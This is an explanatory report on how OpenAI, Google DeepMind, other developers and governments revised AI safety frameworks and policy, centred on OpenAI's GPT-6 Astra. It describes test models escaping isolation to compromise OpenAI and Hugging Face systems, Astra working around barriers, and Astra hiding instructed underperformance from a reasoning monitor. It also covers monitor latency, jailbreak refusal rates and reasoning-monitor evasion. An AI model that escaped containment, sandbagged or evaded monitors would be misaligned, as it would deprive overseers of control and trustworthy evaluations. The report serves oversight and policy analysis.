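In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a halt in development at that level but did not yet specify any safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back one large training run for longer, tightened its security and released Astra on September 3. It has promised to rewrite the framework but had not replaced it by early December.

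### An escape and a warning

The case began earlier that summer, when OpenAI was testing other models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

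OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki blamed this on underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so a wrong capability forecast left a gap in its safeguards. A company can easily miss an error like this, but this one came to light when the models attacked someone else's systems.

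OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, its own experiments had weaker safeguards than those products.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

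On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the incident. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only about six months earlier, in February.

OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It restarted the large training run on August 28, formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, and released it two days later. The training run was for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay OpenAI described affected those versions more than the one it released in September.

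### How strong was the evidence?

OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical because it could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model can also qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI staff therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

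OpenAI's own experts ran the tests that best fit the threshold. They supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Working with up to 64 subordinate agents, Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences. The experts then discovered that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

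Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra had no public internet access in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI's experts gave it web access, which may explain some of the difference.

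OpenAI had to judge whether two successes by its own experts counted as "many" well-protected systems. It could have argued that two were too few, so the designation was fairly cautious, like Anthropic's first use of ASL-3. But the designation had much less serious consequences for OpenAI in September than it would have had in early August, because the same announcement judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

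### What the safeguards had to do

OpenAI required protection against malicious users and harmful actions the model might take on its own. During development, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required each version to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also restricted internal use at first.

For Astra's public release, OpenAI combined the model's own refusals with filters and account monitoring, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. It initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra also had to run under a new monitoring system based on the one OpenAI used internally.

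That system first uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every step, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour.

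OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, so a job that needs 1,000 chip-hours would need about 200 more for monitoring. The percentage varies considerably between jobs. The estimate covers only monitored work, although Constantin's phrase for it, "a fifth of the machine", could suggest all of OpenAI's computing. It shows that OpenAI is devoting substantial computing power to monitoring, but it doesn't measure how much bad behaviour the monitors catch.

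OpenAI also published comparisons with the earlier model, including these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack planted targets outside its assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Monitor caught answers the model had been told to get wrong and hide | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

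Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. Part of that gap may come from how OpenAI built the test. The system card describes jailbreak tests that use prompts written by AI attackers to defeat earlier models, so those models naturally do badly on them. If Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from these tests, it also leaves out the filters that protect the public product, so the whole system should stop more than that.

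But a refusal rate for single requests can make a model seem safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could differ, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI may notice and ban the account. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the answers that got through were.

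The test recorded no attacks on planted targets, which is encouraging, but it covered only two kinds of target in unusually hard hacking tasks. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits on September 9, six days after the release, and now notes that a test with no failures does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Staff told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing it on purpose. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught almost all of the answers Sol got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate poor performance when told to, but doesn't show that it would do so otherwise. OpenAI also used monitors that see the model's actions, and these caught every successful attack when staff told Astra to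 attack the planted targets.

A model that secretly underperformed on capability tests would undermine OpenAI's framework, which uses those tests to decide which thresholds a model has reached. OpenAI relied partly on such tests when it rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The company admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability among its main points.

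### Did the framework compel the pause?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. But Fortune wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

The Hugging Face incident, rather than staff's conclusion about Astra, probably caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18, so it most likely began by August 4, at least two days before staff reached that conclusion. In its September 1 announcement, the company said it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its training systems. In August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which may be true of the whole programme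 but is a poor description of how the pause began.

The framework probably influenced OpenAI's actions more after August 7, when the company paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. But OpenAI did not impose the full halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model, and some training and testing continued under the stricter controls.

OpenAI could answer that the halt applies only after a model has reached Critical, and that before September 1 it merely suspected Astra had. For a model it forecasts will reach Critical, OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development, and it was adding them. On this reading OpenAI complied, but the halt never took effect, because OpenAI announced on the same day both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough.

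Under the alternative reading, a model reaches Critical when it gains the ability, regardless of the date the company gives its finding. OpenAI would then have had to stop developing Astra until it had specified the standard, even while it was still checking the evidence. This reading is more protective but hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly when a model gains an ability. A rule that required a halt once a developer suspected a model had reached Critical would avoid this problem. OpenAI's current wording lets a developer avoid a full halt by finishing its safeguards before making the finding official.

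That isn't necessarily dangerous if the developer restricts the model in the meantime, as OpenAI partly did. But OpenAI chose which work to restrict, and outsiders couldn't tell from the framework whether the restrictions were sufficient.

### Who set the standard, and who checked it?

In the almost 16 months between the framework's publication and the announcement about Astra, OpenAI did not make the update it had planned. Instead, it defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident and was still implementing them on August 18. It therefore specified the safeguards after it had evidence that Astra might be Critical, but before it made the designation official.

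OpenAI's September 1 announcement is the closest thing to a public Critical standard for cybersecurity. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the most dangerous attacks, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI did not publish thresholds for meeting these requirements. The framework requires staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so the company should have such figures internally. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether refusing 91.5% of requests comfortably met the threshold, barely met it, or fell short.

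Timing matters because a company that sets its safety standard while a model is waiting to launch may settle for whatever that model's safeguards can achieve. This is harder to do before the model is finished, when the company doesn't know which result will allow a launch. There is no evidence that OpenAI fitted its standard to a model in this way, but the public record does not rule it out.

OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided, as the framework provides. Both relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. The company has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could have let an independent reviewer read the full report and publish a conclusion.

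Outside organizations tested parts of the system. Irregular measured Astra's abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute examined how well people could monitor its reasoning. The institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what to include in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol, and concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra on tasks where it acts as an agent. It made no claim about whether people could monitor the model well enough overall.

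OpenAI has since arranged more outside scrutiny. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessments could answer some of the questions about Astra, but OpenAI announced them more than ten weeks after the release.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

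While OpenAI was preparing Astra, it also reorganized the people who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) summarized the report on August 17 in *OpenAI preparedness team*. According to that summary, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin's main concern was that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

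OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added OpenAI's response to The Next Web's article and admitted that the publication should have asked the company for comment before running it.

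Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. Jain is responsible for all three areas, which answers part of the concern, but a shared manager is not the same as a group that works on them together. The difference matters for a model like Astra, whose hacking skill made it both more dangerous in the hands of criminals and harder to contain if it misbehaved, and whose ability to hide poor performance could affect tests in every category.

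The reorganization did not in itself breach the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process, and OpenAI still warned about Astra roughly a week later. But the timing was awkward, because the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident and was about to face its first possible Critical model.

### New practices under the old framework

When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. On August 18, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and release, and to better reflect what future models could do and the environments they would work in.

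OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed a larger change, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement would apply even if no test had shown that a model had reached a threshold, so it would depend less on correctly forecasting which model will be dangerous. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

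On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practices in three stages: containing models during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

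The two half-hour periods in the August procedure covered noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it, so they are not directly comparable with the 35 seconds. A fast switch helps little if staff take an hour to decide to use it. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because staff no longer have to make that decision for one especially dangerous kind of failure.

These practices set stricter safeguards than the framework does and cover more of OpenAI's internal work. But in early December 2026, version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, was still in force. OpenAI could therefore relax many of the new practices without revising the framework, as Anthropic could with its training delay.

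OpenAI has meanwhile proposed rules for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The company says its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and argues that shared rules would make it easier for developers to hold back.

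OpenAI wants the first of these checks to test how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra did worse than its predecessor. The company has not yet proposed where to set the first limit or what a model would have to do to pass.

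## How have Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers revised their frameworks?

Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. It added manipulation and misalignment to the risks the framework covers, extended the framework to some internal uses of its models, and raised its security recommendations. It also removed most of the framework's numbers and its statement that it would put a model on hold. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025.

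### A test schedule with a margin

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* started with seven critical capability levels. Each level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Google DeepMind (2024) said that models at the time could not pose these risks, and aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

Google planned to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to flag a model while it was still at least one interval short of a critical level. If a model wasn't flagged, its effective compute could then grow sixfold before the next test without the model crossing that level. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that computing power and algorithms together were growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate a sixfold increase takes almost nine months,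 so the three-month rule would usually have triggered a test first.

Google DeepMind dropped both testing intervals in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The warning must still come before the next round of tests, but outsiders can no longer work out how early. Since version 3.0, Google has tied its assessments to a model's first release outside the company and to later versions that are notably more capable. This is easier to check than "regularly", but it sets no date for testing a model that Google uses only in-house.

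### Seven levels each time

All four versions happen to have seven levels, but Google changed what they cover:

| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining autonomy | 1 | None | None | None |
| Biological and other weapons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, plus 1 tracked level |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
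| Manipulation | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment | None | 2 | 2, as illustrations | 1 tracked level |

The autonomy level covered models that could acquire resources and pay to run copies of themselves. Google said in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of this risk, and that modest security would be enough to guard against misuse. Anthropic had demoted the same ability four months before Google, and OpenAI did so two months after Google. But in September 2025 Google labelled the misalignment section "illustrative only", so the section that replaced the autonomy level was not binding for the next seven months.

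Google did not explain why it dropped the level for models that help experts with doctorates develop new biological threats. The remaining level covered attackers with few resources, and Google later extended it to those with moderate resources. It still does not cover well-funded expert teams, which are the concern of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. But Google widened the domain to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

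The first threshold for AI research changed twice. In 2024 a model met it if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0 the example became overall AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. The two examples may be equally demanding. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. If algorithms advance three times as fast, they improve 27-fold in a year. Combined with the threefold gain in computing power, the total is 81-fold, which equals two normal years of progress.

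The second change clearly loosened the framework. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires that the model has already been used to do so, and it drops the factor of two. A model can therefore reach this level only after the acceleration has begun, and Google's own staff decide what counts as "substantially accelerating".

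### Manipulation goes in

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said Google had developed new tests, including studies with human participants.

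Google calls the level exploratory and recommends only modest security for it, partly because it expects the harm to arrive slowly and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping persuasion. Google's response seems better, because a developer that keeps measuring an ability can relax its safeguards later and is more likely to notice when the ability becomes dangerous.

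### Misalignment and internal use

In version 2.0, Google added two levels for deceptive alignment, its term for AI systems deliberately undermining human control. A model reached the first level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reached the second level when such monitoring was no longer enough, and for that level Google offered only research.

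In version 3.0, Google weakened this section by making monitoring "one possible mitigation", but tightened another by requiring a safety case before any large internal deployment of a model that had reached one of the AI research levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that such models might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into their own work.

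Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made the first misalignment level, previously only illustrative, a tracked capability level, a new category for harm that is significant but not severe. Google must now periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches this level, and add safeguards if internal use would otherwise be unacceptably risky. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls this level arguably the most important of the tracked levels but finds its definition vague and the tests for it unclear.

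Google removed the second level without mentioning it in its changelog. That level described much the same failure OpenAI later saw when a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. Google can still weigh evidence of this failure in its risk assessments, but it no longer has a named level at which it would have to admit that monitoring had stopped working.

Google also changed which internal deployments count, from "large scale" ones to "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build security systems or automate AI research. This is better targeted because it includes small but dangerous projects and excludes large harmless ones, but it leaves more to Google's judgement.

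### What if other developers do less?

In 2024 Google wrote that if a model triggered the alarm before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure no model crossed a capability level without safeguards. In version 2.0 the response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 drops that sentence and lists conditions for accepting the risk. Google may release a model that has reached a misuse level only after an internal body approves its safety case. Only the security conditions apply to further development.

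Those conditions depend partly on other companies. In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google removed that line in version 3.0 but added comparisons with other developers to its criteria for individual decisions. It may judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, and that its own security is adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

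If three developers have models at the same critical level and all fall short of the recommended security, each can point to the other two and conclude that its own security is adequate, so none has to improve. Unlike Google, OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause.

Another edit went in the same direction. Under version 2.0, Google might recommend less security if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 replaces the condition about severe risks with a requirement that those models have weaker security.

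### Better security, looser small print

Google's 2024 framework described five levels of security but did not assign them to particular abilities. Version 2.0 used RAND's scale to assign Level 2 to weapons and cyberattack abilities, Level 3 to models that speed up AI research and Level 4 to models that automate it. Google stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt Level 4.

In April 2026 it raised the recommendation for all three kinds of misuse to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had reduced its commitment to protect against insiders. The GovAI reviewer considers the higher security recommendation and the tracked levels the main improvements in version 3.1.

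Other edits in that version made the framework less demanding. Google had promised to update the framework each year and now promises only to review it. A more capable version of a released model needs a full assessment only if the added capability could also undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It may wait until a model reaches a capability level before deciding on specific safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

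The changelog lists a description of internal governance among the additions. But the new section doesn't name any decision-makers, and the reviewer notes that it doesn't explain who can block a deployment. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, reached none of its critical levels. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a much stronger model against both the critical and the tracked levels. It reported that AI was automating some components of AI research while people remained involved, but that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. On that finding, Argon falls short of the first AI research level, which requires a substantial speedup in progress.

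A month later Anthropic declared its own threshold met, partly because of models it expected to build. Google could not reach its level on the basis of expected models, because its definition covers only acceleration that has already happened. The two companies' findings therefore don't reliably show which of them is further along.

Google also arranged independent testing of Argon for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which went further than its framework's text. The framework requires outside help only where Google thinks it appropriate.

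### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish frameworks before the summit in France. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that Google released version 2.0 the week before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs the same month, so the summit deadline probably explains the timing better than any test result.

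xAI's text was a draft for future models. The company promised a revision within three months and adopted its Risk Management Framework after six. The adopted text set pass marks: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check such figures, which is a gain. But the first measures refusals rather than ability, the weakness OpenAI found in its own old scores, and a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second.

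xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) raises a further problem. xAI can deploy that model as one agent or as several working together, but it ran its tests on the single agent unless it stated otherwise. A group of agents may be able to do things that one cannot.

Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk, and would not release one that gave significant help towards a catastrophe. Meta wrote these rules when it was publishing the weights of its main models. Safeguards do little once a model's weights are public, so they could hardly make a dangerous model safe enough to release. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The same rules are easier to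 satisfy for a closed model because Meta can filter requests and ban users. A change in release policy can therefore change what a framework requires in practice, even if its text stays the same.

In the first versions of their frameworks, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold unless adequate safeguards were in place. Microsoft's promise resembles the one Anthropic later gave up.

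None of the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 comparison is Chinese, although Zhipu AI, which is based in Beijing, signed the commitments in Seoul.

The table covers the revisions by Google and xAI described above.

| Company and date | Main change | Stated trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Misalignment and security levels added; autonomy level and test intervals dropped | Work with outside experts and use on Gemini 2.0, according to Google DeepMind (2025) | Tighter on strength of safeguards; looser on standard of evidence, discretion; mixed on range |
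| Google, September 2025 | Manipulation and large internal deployments added; hold and one cyber level dropped | Lessons from use and evolving industry practice | Looser on height of the threshold, discretion; mixed on range |
| Google, April 2026 | Tracked levels and stronger security added; second misalignment level dropped | Spotting less extreme risks sooner | Tighter on height of the threshold, strength of safeguards; looser on discretion |
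| xAI, August 2025 | Pass marks added to the draft | Planned revision of a draft | Tighter on standard of evidence, discretion |

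## How have governments revised AI policy after capability surprises?

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the US government early access to their most capable models. Sixteen months earlier, he had revoked an order that required some developers to report their safety tests. Between those two decisions, Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models because of their hacking skill. Trump's change in policy is one of the clearest cases of a government changing course after a capability surprise, meaning a model result or a change in the pace of progress that clearly departs from what policymakers expected.

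Most other revisions have a weaker link to capability surprises, or none. Governments also change policy because an election brings in new leaders, because they fear falling behind other countries, or because companies persuade them to. To judge whether a surprise led to a revision, it helps to check whether officials gave it as their reason, whether they had already planned the change, and whether the new policy addresses the danger the surprise revealed.

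### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

In July 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown how quickly language models were improving, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Joe Biden made part of this mandatory in an executive order that October. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

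No known model had used 10²⁶ operations by then, so Biden was preparing for future models. He also told the Commerce Department to define the threshold more carefully and keep it up to date. The department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when he left office. California later adopted the same number in its AI safety law, SB 53.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and soon afterwards described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, so the election is enough to explain it, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, on the same day.

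Three days after the repeal, Trump gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, so it appeared in July 2025. The plan's main aim was to win a race with China. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, after OpenAI and others asked for relief from state laws. It also warned that powerful models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and directed the federal AI institute to test for these risks.

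In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation. CAISI kept much of the institute's main work. Its voluntary tests of unreleased models, which focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, began under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine.

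### What Mythos changed in Washington

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which outside partners should get it early. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

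The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes this more simply as time to assess models before release. The difference would matter for a model like Mythos, which selected partners used long before the public could. Officials would see such a model well before the public but no more than 30 days before the partners.

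There is good evidence that Mythos prompted the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes it as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences as models like Mythos reveal vulnerabilities. The executive in CPO Magazine says Mythos sped up the return to pre-release testing. Trump did not name the model in the order, but he wrote that advanced capabilities bring new national security concerns.

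The order's subject is stronger evidence, because almost every measure concerns hacking and none concerns biological weapons. Anthropic had been using its stricter biology safeguards for a year, and OpenAI had been strengthening its own, so officials would probably have included biology if they had been rethinking AI risk in general.

Mythos helps explain why Trump signed an order, but competition and lobbying had more influence on its terms, which place few demands on developers. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In May Trump cancelled a stricter version, saying that it could have hurt American competitiveness, and CIO Dive reports that industry had pushed back against it. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, got the period cut to 30 days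 and kept the arrangement voluntary. Sacks and a White House economic official also pushed for the clause that rules out mandatory licensing.

The order modestly tightens the 2025 policy by creating a new process for testing models, but it is still looser than Biden's order because no developer has to take part. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was public, and developers could calculate before training whether they would pass it. The new order's test of hacking skill measures the danger more directly, but its threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot see where it lies or whether officials have moved it.

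Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that they still had not published it, so the public could not see what they were asking developers to do.

On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A new name alone doesn't change developers' obligations to the government. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

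A change in who directs the institute could matter more. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that institute officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If a developer's tests go badly, the people who judge the results may now be closer to politicians who want the product released.

The next federal changes will be harder to trace to any one cause. Two days after the June order, House members from both parties proposed a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The administration had already asked Congress in March to override burdensome state laws, so the idea was not a response to the order. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy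 Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, and they list planned investigations of AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), now advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which the June order depends on.

### Britain from Bletchley to Manchester

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law for the time being. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They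 agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to address them, but accepted no binding duties. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to test models.

The emphasis changed quickly, and the timing and the focus on the most capable models suggest that GPT-4 and its rivals were a major cause. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead internationally on the issue, which would have been a reason to hold a summit even if the models had surprised nobody.

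Labour promised to go further in its 2024 election manifesto, with binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but delayed the bill after winning. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put it off, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. That June they postponed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither reason was a change in what models could do, though models improved quickly in those months.

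That same February, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. He announced the change days after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. As in Washington, the change was smaller than the new name implied, because the institute kept working on how to control advanced AI and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

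On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes an agreement he wants to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which he calls the Manchester Compact. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
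- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would go further on incident reporting and outside checks than the Bletchley declaration did, but countries have yet to negotiate how it would work or whether it would be binding. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's latest budget put £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, protection for public services, and frontier model testing.

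Burnham's stated reason fits the definition of a capability surprise almost exactly. He said frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". Two days earlier, he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind.

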